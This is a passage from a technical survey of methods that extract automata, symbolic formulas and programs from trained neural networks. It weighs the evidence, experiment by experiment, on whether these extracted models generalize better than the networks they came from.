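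In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 state neurons to determine whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, a task that an automaton with two states can do. The training set contained every string of up to 10 symbols. At regular points during training, they extracted an automaton from the network, assigning two strings to the same state only if the network gave them the same internal vector. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string, which amounts to memorization. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until the automaton was finite. At that moment the network became accurate at every length they tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

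Their explanation is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can pull two nearby states together if both require the same answers whatever symbols follow. In their experiment, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged met this condition. The theory also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small initial weights. Once a network's states have merged in this way, an automaton extracted from it cannot improve on it. An automaton can beat its network only when the network's states are separated well enough for someone to read off the right table, but not yet stable enough for the network to follow that table over a long string.

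### Right automata from unreliable networks

Wang and colleagues caught networks in this condition. They used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages, and trained networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. Instead of a grid, they used k-means clustering, which sorts the network's states into K groups of nearby points. For each group and symbol they kept the most frequent transition, and then minimized. They tested the networks and automata on 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols for each grammar. These are the accuracies at the last stage of training that they report:

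| Valid strings | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | Automaton, 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only 1s | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2. Repetitions of 10 | 97% | 2% | 100% |
| 3. No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 4. No three 0s in a row | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 5. Even number of 0s and of 1s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6. Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
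| 7. 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any number of each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper labels these figures "classification errors", but they must be accuracies, because the table has 1.0 for short strings, on which the networks reached 100% accuracy according to the text.

On four of the seven grammars, only the automaton was right. On grammar 3, after 10 passes through the training data, the network was right on 99% of short strings and 9% of long ones, and the extracted automaton was already perfect. With more training, the network's accuracy on long strings went to 55%, 51%, 81%, 100%, 96% and 86%. Its accuracy on short strings never fell below 99%, so someone who looked only at those could not have known when to stop training.

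An accuracy of 0.8% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing. Only about one in 17 million random strings of 200 symbols contains no run of three 0s, so the right answer is practically always "invalid", and the network must have accepted almost everything. This fits the drift explanation. Once three 0s in a row have occurred, the network has to retain that information until the end of the string, and it probably lost it along the way.

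The automaton was not always more accurate than the network. On grammar 5, extraction failed until the network itself was perfect, which took 800 passes. On grammar 7, after 40 passes, the network was right on 94% of the test strings and the automaton on 0.2%. Extraction also depends on K. Wang and colleagues ran it 130 times for each grammar, on ten networks with K from 3 to 15, and got a fully correct automaton 75% of the time on average, but only half the time on grammar 3. Most failures came from small values of K, which force different states into the same group.

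### Wrong automata that still win

In practice nobody has the true grammar to check an automaton against, so Wang and colleagues also looked at automata they knew to be wrong. These automata, mentioned earlier, scored 93% and 98% on short strings but beat their networks on longer ones. They came from networks with only nine state neurons, trained on grammars 3 and 4. As the strings grew from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer.

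It would be surprising if an automaton with a faulty table really became more reliable on longer strings, and in Omlin and Giles's experiment the larger automata became less reliable. The apparent improvement probably arose because the mix of valid and invalid test strings changed with length. Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportions, and for grammar 4 the share of valid strings falls from 21% at 20 symbols to 1.7% at 50 and 0.03% at 100. A program that rejected everything would score 79%, 98% and 99.97% at these lengths. An automaton that tends to reject strings will therefore seem to improve as they get longer, whether or not it has the rule right.

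Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation. They suggest that the networks wrongly accept many invalid strings, while the wrong automata still reject most of the strings that the right ones would. So the networks do fail, but the automata might not look successful on a test that had equal numbers of valid and invalid strings, or that reported results for the two separately. Wang and colleagues also picked these two grammars because networks trained on them were more sensitive to having few neurons, which favoured the automata.

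Automata that match the true grammar classify every string correctly, so changing the mix of test strings cannot lower their accuracy.

### A messy automaton can be the honest one

The work discussed so far aimed for a correct automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, aimed for one that agrees with the network and got very different results.

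They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string is valid, and the second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies. Here the network is the teacher. The first kind of question is easy to answer by running the network on the string.

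To answer the second kind of query, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a rough partition of the network's states, which at first puts all of them in one region. When the automaton and the partition disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it. Either the automaton is wrong, and L* gets its counterexample, or the partition is too coarse, and the method splits a region. The method adds a state to the automaton only when the network's behaviour on some string requires it, so any complexity in the automaton comes from the network.

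When the networks had learned their languages, the method worked very well. For all seven Tomita grammars, it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. But some networks with perfect test scores had not learned the rule. One language consists of strings with one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to 5, with lower-case letters scattered among them. The network classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language. The method kept searching, and 85 seconds later it found that the network accepts "aca11", which is not in the language because it has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. More counterexamples followed. When time ran out, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and on more than 99.9% of sampled strings at every length.

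This single run shows Zhou's dilemma. The automaton at 9.5 seconds generalizes better than the network, while the final one describes the network much better and shares its mistakes. Omlin and Giles's rule would select the early one, since it is small and fits all the training strings. That rule is good for recognizing the language, but it would give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know whether the network was safe to use.

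In the 1996 experiment, the larger automata had almost the same error rate as the networks on strings of 1,000 symbols. They may have been more faithful to the networks than the smaller automata were, making the same mistakes on the same strings, or they may have made different mistakes at a similar rate. Omlin and Giles report accuracy but not fidelity, so we can't tell which from their figures.

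Weiss and colleagues found similar flaws in other networks. A network trained to recognize simple email addresses scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A network trained on simple bracketed lists accepted strings that never close the bracket, and its automaton grew to 441 states. In the extended version of the paper, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) treat an automaton much larger than the language needs as a sign that the network failed to learn the intended rule.

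An automaton's size alone is weak evidence, though. The email automaton had 134 states when the search timed out, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to random, so it described neither the language nor the network. L* can produce large automata because it handles irregular behaviour poorly. The counterexamples are much better evidence, because anyone can run the network on "25.net" and check its output.

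A finite automaton also cannot count without bound, whatever the extraction method, because it has finitely many states. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on balanced parentheses nested up to 11 deep, and each automaton that L* proposed handled nesting only to some fixed depth, at best 8. The automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings, but each would have to fail on nesting deeper than its limit. If the test strings are more deeply nested than the training strings, rather than longer, a finite automaton can therefore generalize worse than the network.

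### Larger networks and real data

Omlin and Giles's grid does not scale to modern recurrent networks. With 50 state values, even q = 2 gives about 10¹⁵ regions. When Weiss and colleagues ran it for up to 1,000 seconds, it often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing, and the unfinished automata could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. More recent methods split the space only where necessary, or use clusters. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to inputs that are vectors of real numbers, as in most practical uses, rather than symbols from a short list.

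The best recent evidence on real data comes from *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026). A transducer is an automaton that also writes output as it reads, for example turning "cat" into "cats". Ginn and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to inflect words, convert spelling into pronunciation and modernize historical spellings. During training, they added a penalty that pushes the network's states toward fixed points, which should make the states easier to cluster. They then grouped the states with k-means and split any group whose states had different next steps.

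They also compared their transducers with ones that a standard algorithm learned directly from the same data, a control that the 1996 experiment lacked. The extracted transducers were more accurate on 40 of the 44 datasets in the main results, often by a wide margin, so training a network first clearly helped here. On Cebuano inflection, the extracted transducer scored 86.5% and the best directly learned one 13.5%. Some runs of the direct method hit a one-day time limit, which may have lowered its accuracy, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

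The main results do not include the networks' own accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the transducers also beat the networks. The transducers weren't especially simple either. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer had 280 states, while a hand-written one had the same accuracy with 30.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to replace with a finite automaton. A transformer looks back over the whole input at every step instead of carrying a fixed set of state neurons forward, so it has no obvious space to divide into regions. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that treats the transformer as a black box, approximates its behaviour with a machine that has continuous states, and then converts that machine into a finite automaton. Ginn and colleagues describe the results of such attempts as mixed.

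One difficulty is that the transformer may not have learned the automaton's states. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers on three languages defined by automata, then trained a simple classifier to identify the automaton's current state from the transformer's internal activity. Accuracy was perfect on two of the languages. On the third, the best transformer predicted only 98.3% of symbols acceptably, and the gap was even clearer in its internal activity.

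State-space models are a more natural target because they carry a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) trained one to follow automata on strings of at most 8 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 500. The model generalized to longer strings better than two kinds of recurrent network with the same state size. The paper did not extract an automaton from the model, so it does not show how much accuracy a discrete version would add.

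## Replacing parts of a network with formulas

Automata suit strings of symbols better than they suit quantities such as mass and distance, so researchers working with quantities replace parts of a network with formulas. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the density of matter around clumps of dark matter. On clumps denser than any in the training data, the network's error more than doubled, while the error of a formula extracted from it rose by a tenth.

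### Splitting the problem up

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression assumes a form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants, while symbolic regression also varies the form. Most symbolic regression programs imitate natural selection. They start with many random formulas, change some symbols or swap pieces between formulas, and keep those with low error and few symbols.

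The cost of this search grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so it is hopeless on raw data about hundreds of interacting bodies. Cranmer and colleagues got round this with a graph network, which treats its input as a set of objects (nodes) with links between them. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. A small neural network, the message function, takes the properties of two linked nodes and returns a list of numbers called a message.
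2. The graph network adds up all the messages that arrive at each node.
3. A second small network, the node function, takes this sum and the node's own properties and returns the prediction for that node.

If the nodes are planets, a message can correspond to the force one planet exerts on another, and the sum of the messages a planet receives can correspond to the net force on it. The node function then only has to divide this sum by the planet's mass to get its acceleration.

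Every pair of nodes uses the same message function, so the function has only a handful of inputs, few enough for symbolic regression to handle. Fitting the two functions separately also makes the search much smaller. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once would mean testing 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching separately means testing only two billion formulas.

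### From messages to formulas

The procedure of Cranmer and colleagues has four steps.

1. Train the graph network with a sparsity penalty. Each message has 100 components, and training penalizes their average size as well as the prediction error. This pushes components that the network doesn't need towards zero.
2. Record what goes into and comes out of the message function on training examples, and fit formulas to the components that still vary. Do the same for the node function.
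3. Choose one formula for each function. The search returns the best formula at every level of complexity, which is roughly a count of symbols. The chosen formula is the one with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity, compared with the next simpler candidate.
4. Put the formulas in place of the functions and refit their constants to the training data.

The penalty has a mathematical motivation. Suppose that the network predicts the motion of a body correctly however many neighbours the body has. With one neighbour, the node function φ must turn the message m₁ into the force f₁. With two, it must turn m₁ + m₂ into f₁ + f₂. Therefore

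φ(m₁ + m₂) = φ(m₁) + φ(m₂)

and φ must be linear in the messages. If a message has only as many components as the force, φ can usually be inverted, and each message is then the true force, perhaps rotated or stretched. With 100 free components, a message can also contain anything that φ ignores, and symbolic regression then has to find a formula for the mixture.

One of their simulations shows how the third step works. Particles attracted each other with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The best formula of complexity 14 had an error of 2.48, the best of complexity 16 an error of 0.466, and the best of complexity 18 an error of 0.42. Going from 14 to 16 scores ln(2.48/0.466)/2 = 0.84, and going from 16 to 18 scores only 0.05. The rule picks complexity 16:

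message = (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r²

Here m₂ is the other particle's mass, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances to it. This form is correct because Δx/r and Δy/r give only the direction of the force, leaving one factor of 1/r for its strength. Like Omlin and Giles's choice of the smallest consistent automaton, the rule needs no out-of-distribution data.

Extraction often fails when nothing limits the messages. Cranmer and colleagues simulated six force laws and listed where extraction succeeded and failed for four of them, each in two and three dimensions. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the two-dimensional tests in their paper on *SymTorch*, a software library that automates the procedure. They scored two message components for each law. The table shows how often symbolic regression found the right form.

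| Limit on messages | 2020 (of 8 simulations) | Tan and colleagues (of 8 components) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Sparsity penalty | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty for straying from random noise | 4 | 4 |
| Only as many components as the force | 8 | 8 |
| Components removed gradually in training | not tried | 8 |

Some of the successes in the last column are partial. For springs, the two formulas from the unrestricted network contain only the vertical distance. In 2020 the unrestricted networks predicted the particles' motion about as well as those with the sparsity penalty, so their accuracy did not indicate that extraction would fail.

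These experiments tested whether the formula had the right form. Only the dark-matter experiment measured whether a formula generalizes better than its network.

### The dark-matter test

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and linked those within 50 distance units of each other (one unit is about 3 million light years). The network had to predict each halo's overdensity, which is the density there minus the average density, divided by the average. An overdensity of 1 means twice the average density.

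After training with the sparsity penalty, only one of the 100 message components still carried information. Symbolic regression gave the formula

overdensity of halo i = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇), summed over neighbours j

where M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and the C's are constants. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so the second line is almost a switch: neighbours within a certain distance count about equally, and those much farther away count for practically nothing. A simpler formula that scientists had designed by hand also adds up the mass nearby, with a sharp cutoff at 20 units. Its average error was 0.121, against 0.0882 for the new formula.

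For the out-of-distribution test, Cranmer and colleagues removed every halo with an overdensity above 1, which was 20% of the data. They trained a new network on the rest, extracted a formula again and got the same form. They then refitted its constants to the same 80% of the halos. These are the average absolute errors:

| | Training halos (overdensity up to 1) | Held-out halos (above 1) |
|---|---|---|
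| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error was 22% lower than the formula's on the training halos, but the formula's error was 37% lower than the network's on the held-out halos. Some of the network's lead on the training halos could be due to overfitting.

The paper does not report fidelity, but these figures imply that the two models' predictions for the held-out halos differed by at least 0.053 on average. This is because two models' average errors cannot differ by more than the average distance between their predictions.

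### Why the formula extrapolates better

The network's output is made of straight pieces, because each unit outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. With enough pieces, the network can fit almost any curve within the range of the training data, but outside that range its output continues along the last piece. A formula has a fixed form and a few constants, so it misses small irregularities inside the range but keeps the same form outside it.

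Suppose the true curve is x² with wobbles of up to 0.02, and the training data run from x = 0 to x = 1. The network can learn the wobbles, while the formula x² is off by up to 0.02. At x = 3, the true value is about 9 and the formula gives 9. The network's output at x = 1 is about 1 with a slope of about 2, and it continues in a roughly straight line, so it gives about 5 at x = 3. But if the true curve stays level at 1 beyond x = 1, the network's 5 is too high by 4 and the formula's 9 is too high by 8. A formula extrapolates better only when its form still holds outside the training range.

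The dark-matter formula is itself a straight line in eᵢ, so the contrast there is weaker than in this example. The formula's advantage probably comes from its slope being fitted to all the training halos, whereas the network's slope at the edge of its range depends mostly on the relatively few halos there.

Those halos were also a biased sample, because Cranmer and colleagues split the data by the correct answer rather than by the inputs. Among halos whose surroundings suggest an overdensity of about 1, the training data kept only those whose actual overdensity was below 1. A flexible network can learn to guess too low for such halos, while a rigid formula is less able to fit that bias. Some of the network's failure may therefore come from this split, and the network might have done better if the data had been split by halo mass or number of neighbours.

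### How much one test can show

The comparison uses one dataset and one split, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across networks trained from different seeds. The formula's form came from the network, but its final constants came from refitting to the data, and the paper gives no score for the formula before refitting. Still, each constant differs by less than 5% between the fit to all the data and the fit to the 80% that leaves out the densest halos, which is good evidence that one form fits both ranges.

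Running the hand-designed formula on the same split would have been a useful control. If its error had also risen by only a tenth, almost any sensible formula would extrapolate well here, and the network's only contribution would be finding a more accurate one.

The problem was also well suited to formulas. The halos came from a simulation of gravity, which follows a simple law, and adding up nearby mass was already known to work. Cranmer and colleagues limit the result to "this problem" when they report it, but they later make a broader claim than one experiment can support, that an extracted symbolic model "will generalize better than the same neural network".

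### Rediscovering gravity

The same approach has worked on real observations. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data on the orbits of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) and used the next three years for validation. The network learned to predict each body's acceleration, along with one number per body that served as its mass. Symbolic regression on the message function then tried over a hundred million formulas, and Newton's law of gravitation scored best.

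The formula predicted the orbits over the three years better than the network did, even with the masses the network had learned, so the improvement must have come from the formula's new form. Those masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. Refitting them with the formula in place cut the error to 1.6% and made the predicted orbits as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

This is a different kind of generalization from the dark-matter test. The validation years contain the same bodies at mostly familiar distances, but the prediction is much longer. The network learned to predict accelerations for a single half-hour step, and three years is more than 52,000 steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Small errors add up, much as they do in a recurrent network on a long string, and the network's orbits visibly departed from the true ones after several months.

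Lemos and colleagues also write that the formula should generalize to any scale and can model the dynamics of galaxies, but they did not test this. Centuries of other evidence give physicists good reasons to trust Newton's law far beyond the solar system, but they would have no such evidence for a previously unknown law.

The network's design also imposed Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (every force has an equal and opposite one), and the network learned from randomly rotated training data that direction in space doesn't matter. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law of gravity without such assumptions. Tan and colleagues contrast this with transformers that Vafa, Chang and others (2025) trained on planetary motion. The transformers predicted well, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different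 samples.

Tan and colleagues found a similar contrast with a textbook equation for how heat spreads along a line. They trained two networks of the same design on ten data points, adding a penalty to one for breaking the heat equation. Symbolic regression recovered the correct solution from the network with the penalty, with constants accurate to two decimal places, but not from the other. The penalty works well when scientists already know the governing equation, but they have the least need for a discovery method in that case.

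### Turning recurrent networks into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, combined formulas with the automata of the previous section. They trained small recurrent networks on simple tasks with lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers or summing the last five entries. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that got every test example right. Their method looks for a pattern in the network's internal states. If a state variable takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once every state is expressed as whole numbers or bits, the method lists the network's transitions in a table, finds a short formula for the table and writes it as a Python program.

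This produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. In some of the failed tasks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and no short formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored its information in a continuous quantity that didn't break up into whole numbers.

The experiment cannot show a program outperforming its network in-distribution, because Michaud and colleagues discarded every task on which the network scored below 100%. They report no comparison on longer lists, where a difference might appear. For binary addition, the program uses the method taught in school, which adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the sum and carries the rest. This would work at any length if the loop ran for longer, whereas the network would work only if its carry value did not drift.

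People can also prove things about a program, an advantage that Michaud and colleagues stress in the journal version of the paper. They translated the addition program into Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and proved it correct. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the code fixes the length at ten bits. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could run the original network on every pair.

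### Ordinary data and language models

Formulas usually do badly on data with no known simple law behind them, which is most data. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) extracted formulas from whole networks on 20 datasets, covering subjects such as house prices and fuel consumption. The formulas had an average R² of only about 0.35 on test data, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average.

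Dhar and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two kinds of model. Ordinary networks learn irregular functions with many steep slopes, which short formulas cannot match. They trained the networks with a penalty for steep slopes, which improved the formulas on all 20 datasets, by about 0.05 on average. Some gains were tiny, but a few were large, such as the rise from 0.11 to 0.33 on data about football players.

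The penalty makes the network smoother but often less accurate. On California house prices, a moderate penalty reduced the network's R² from 0.77 to 0.56. The search for formulas was also rather weak, with only ten generations and the four basic arithmetic operations. A stronger search program produced the same mismatch on the house-price data, the only dataset it was tried on. None of these tests used out-of-distribution data, so the formulas could still degrade less than the networks there, but they would start from much lower accuracy.

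Tan and colleagues replaced three of the 28 MLP layers in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with formulas. MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Each of these layers takes in and puts out 1,536 numbers per token, far too many for symbolic regression. So the researchers first kept only the 32 directions along which the inputs varied most in their data and the 8 along which the outputs did, then fitted formulas to compute the 8 output values from the 32 input values.

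They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Version of the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.62 |
| Three layers compressed to 32 inputs and 8 outputs | 13.73 |
| The same layers replaced with formulas | 13.76 |
| The same layers bypassed | 17.59 |

The model ran 8.3% faster, but the surrogate was clearly worse than the original on text from the same source as the data used to fit it. Nearly all the damage came from the compression; the formulas copied the compressed layers almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues did not test the surrogate on other text, and they warn that it may do worse there.

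They also fitted formulas to the answers of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems. For multiplying x₀ by x₁, the selection rule chose

x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)

The first term is the right answer. The second is small for most inputs and presumably reproduces the model's mistakes, though the model probably doesn't compute a sine. The correct formula was also among the candidates for multiplication, addition and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but each time the rule selected a more complicated one. The plain product would multiply more accurately, but it would leave out the errors that Tan and colleagues were trying to study.

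## Replacing a control policy with a program

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) trained neural policies to drive a simulated racing car and then extracted short programs from them. The networks crashed on all four new tracks, while the programs finished all four. Later work showed that a neural policy can also finish these tracks if its training reward favours slower driving.

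### From network to program

Verma and colleagues searched for a program whose actions were close to the network's. Trying many programs and keeping the one that earns the most reward works badly, because similar programs can earn very different rewards. A small change to a program can make the car hit a wall.

The method starts with a handwritten "sketch", a small grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. In this case, the sketch allowed if-then-else rules that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. The search itself has five steps.

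1. Train a neural policy and record what it observes and does during one lap.
2. Generate programs that act similarly on those observations, and start with the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap. For each moment of it, record what the network would have done, and add this to the examples.
4. Try programs with a similar structure, tune their constants, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the network's on all the examples.
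5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is needed because an imperfect program gets the car into positions that the network never reaches, such as heading for a wall, and the first lap gives no guidance there. Without this step, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a race.

On a difficult track called Aalborg, the search found this rule for the accelerator:

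acceleration = 3.97 (T − r) + 0.01 S + 48.79 (r′ − r)

Here r is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and r′ is its previous value. T is the target engine speed, which is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. S is the sum of the last five gaps between target and engine speed. The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change, as in any PID controller.

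Suppose the car is off the centre line and the engine speed has just risen from 0.29 to 0.30. The first term gives 0.40 and the second adds less than 0.01, but the third subtracts 0.49. The program therefore eases off even though the engine is still well below its target speed. It reads only two of the 29 available sensors and uses the same target engine speed on straights and in bends.

### The race on unseen tracks

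Verma and colleagues trained one network on Aalborg and another on an easier track, CG-Speedway-1. They then ran each network and its program on two other tracks of comparable difficulty. Lap times are in minutes and seconds.

| Trained on | Driven on | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG-Speedway-1 | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
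| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg | Aalborg | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The network did help the search for a program. When Verma and colleagues searched without a network to imitate, their best program took 2:07 per lap on the easier track, and they found none that could finish on Aalborg.

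But the program was not a close copy of the network. It took 13% longer than the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% longer on Aalborg, where it also earned 23% less reward per step. Its steering varied much less. The paper doesn't report how closely the program's actions matched the network's, so it is hard to say how much of the network's behaviour the program explains.

The slow laps may also explain the result, since a car that takes bends slowly is less likely to leave an unfamiliar track, whatever kind of policy controls it. Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed sketch can act as a regularizer, and it may have done so here by ruling out fast driving. Towell and Shavlik regularized their DNA networks too, but Verma and colleagues did not do the same for their network, which would have meant training it to drive more cautiously.

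The table gives only one result per track. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up by members of the same group, notes that the simulator is not deterministic even with a fixed random seed. But the crashes were not due to chance, because a later team saw the same pattern in three separate runs.

### Getting out of a tighter parking space

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks in which the agent has to repeat a manoeuvre. In one, a car must pull out of a space between two parked cars without touching them. The parked cars were 12 to 13.5 metres apart in training but only 11 to 12 metres apart in the test, so the car had to go back and forth more times.

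Their programs are state machines. They resemble the automata extracted from recurrent networks, except that each state, called a mode, has an action attached. The parking program drives forward and to the left until it is about 0.3 metres from the car in front, then backward and to the right until it is about as close to the car behind. It repeats these two modes until it has room to leave, then straightens up. In a tighter space, it repeats them more times.

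Inala and colleagues ran each method five times and kept the policy that did best in training. The parking program succeeded on every test run. The network did well in training, but its movements had no repeating pattern, and it collided in the tighter spaces.

The programs had an advantage on only some of the eight tasks. The shifts included a heavier pendulum and, for a small drone, a course twice as long. The networks also coped with the shift on four tasks: the pendulum, a swimming robot, a two-link robot arm and an underpowered car on a hill. With the car, the network was faster in the test, reaching the goal in about 215 time steps, compared with about 290 for the program.

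These programs also did not come from networks. Each learned from a "teacher" that used a model of the physics to find a good sequence of moves for each starting position, then adjusted its solutions to make them easier for the program to imitate. So the experiment compares programs with networks, but can't show that an explanation generalizes better than the network it explains.

### Giving the networks the same advantages

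In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four papers that had reported better generalization from programs, including the two by Verma's group and the one by Inala's. They reran the comparisons on the racing simulator, the parking task and a grid world called Karel.

For racing, they changed the reward so that the network learned to drive more slowly. With the original reward, the networks crashed on the new tracks in all three runs, as in 2018. These are the results with the cautious reward:

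| Training track | Networks trained | Could finish a lap there | Of those, could also finish the new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 30 | 13 | 76% (CG track 2), 69% (E-Road) |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 | 100% (both tracks) |

This shows that a neural policy can generalize to these tracks, and that the original reward was a large part of the problem. Verma's method was still more dependable, succeeding in all three of the runs that Rajabpour and colleagues report. Most of the cautious networks never learned to finish a lap on their own training track, so only about three in ten of all those trained could finish any given new track. Someone who wanted a working neural policy could discard the failures without testing them on a new track, but would have to do more training.

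Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would also crash on new tracks if the search had optimized them better for the training track. They did not test this, but it fits the lap times, since the faster policy was the one that crashed.

Neural racing policies have also improved considerably since 2018. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten et al., 2026) reports that a single neural policy generalized reliably to unseen vehicles in the game Gran Turismo 7. This is little evidence of how well it would handle new tracks, but it makes the 2018 network look like a weak baseline.

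### Seeing less of the grid

In Karel, a simulated robot moves around a grid and does tasks such as climbing stairs or escaping a maze. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that programs written for small grids still worked on grids of 100 by 100 cells, while networks did not. But the programs could only test the cells next to the robot, for example whether the way ahead was clear. One of the networks took the whole grid as input, which looks very different when the grid is 100 cells wide.

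Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network on the same local information as the programs. Local information alone isn't enough to climb stairs, because the robot's surroundings can look identical on the way up and down, so they also gave the network its previous action as an input. After training on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells, the network had a perfect average score on the large grids in four of the five tasks. In the maze, for instance, a robot that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

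The network failed on the fifth task, Harvester, averaging 0.59 out of 1 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one. Restricting the inputs also wasn't enough on its own, and the network had to be simple as well. Trivedi and colleagues had tried a recurrent network with the same local view, and it often failed to learn even the small grids.

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the benefit of fewer inputs to avoiding shortcuts. A program that reads two sensors has fewer chances to learn a shortcut than a network that reads every input.

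It matters whether a person or the search chose those inputs. In Karel, the designers of the programming language limited programs to nearby cells, and the network did well once its inputs were limited in the same way. In the racing experiment, the search selected two of the 29 sensors. A method that finds which inputs to ignore is useful, even if a person could then build a network that reads only those two sensors.

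### Parking again

The parking task was hard for every method. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 15 networks and used Inala's method to train 30 programs, then tested each from 100 starting positions in both the training and the test range.

| | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training range | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100 starts, training range | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
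| Solved all 100 starts, tighter spaces | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The two have about the same average success in tighter spaces. The programs' success fell much less, but mainly because it started so low.

The last two rows are more useful to someone who has to choose a policy before seeing the tighter spaces and would keep the policies that never failed in training. Both programs that passed this test also solved every tighter space, and none of the six networks did. Two programs is a very small sample, but this is the best evidence in the paper that programs have a real advantage on the old benchmarks.

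If 2 programs in 30 solve everything, the best of five runs will be such a program only about 29% of the time. So Inala and colleagues may have been lucky, or the rerun may have differed from the original in some way that made the task harder.

### Where programs might really be better

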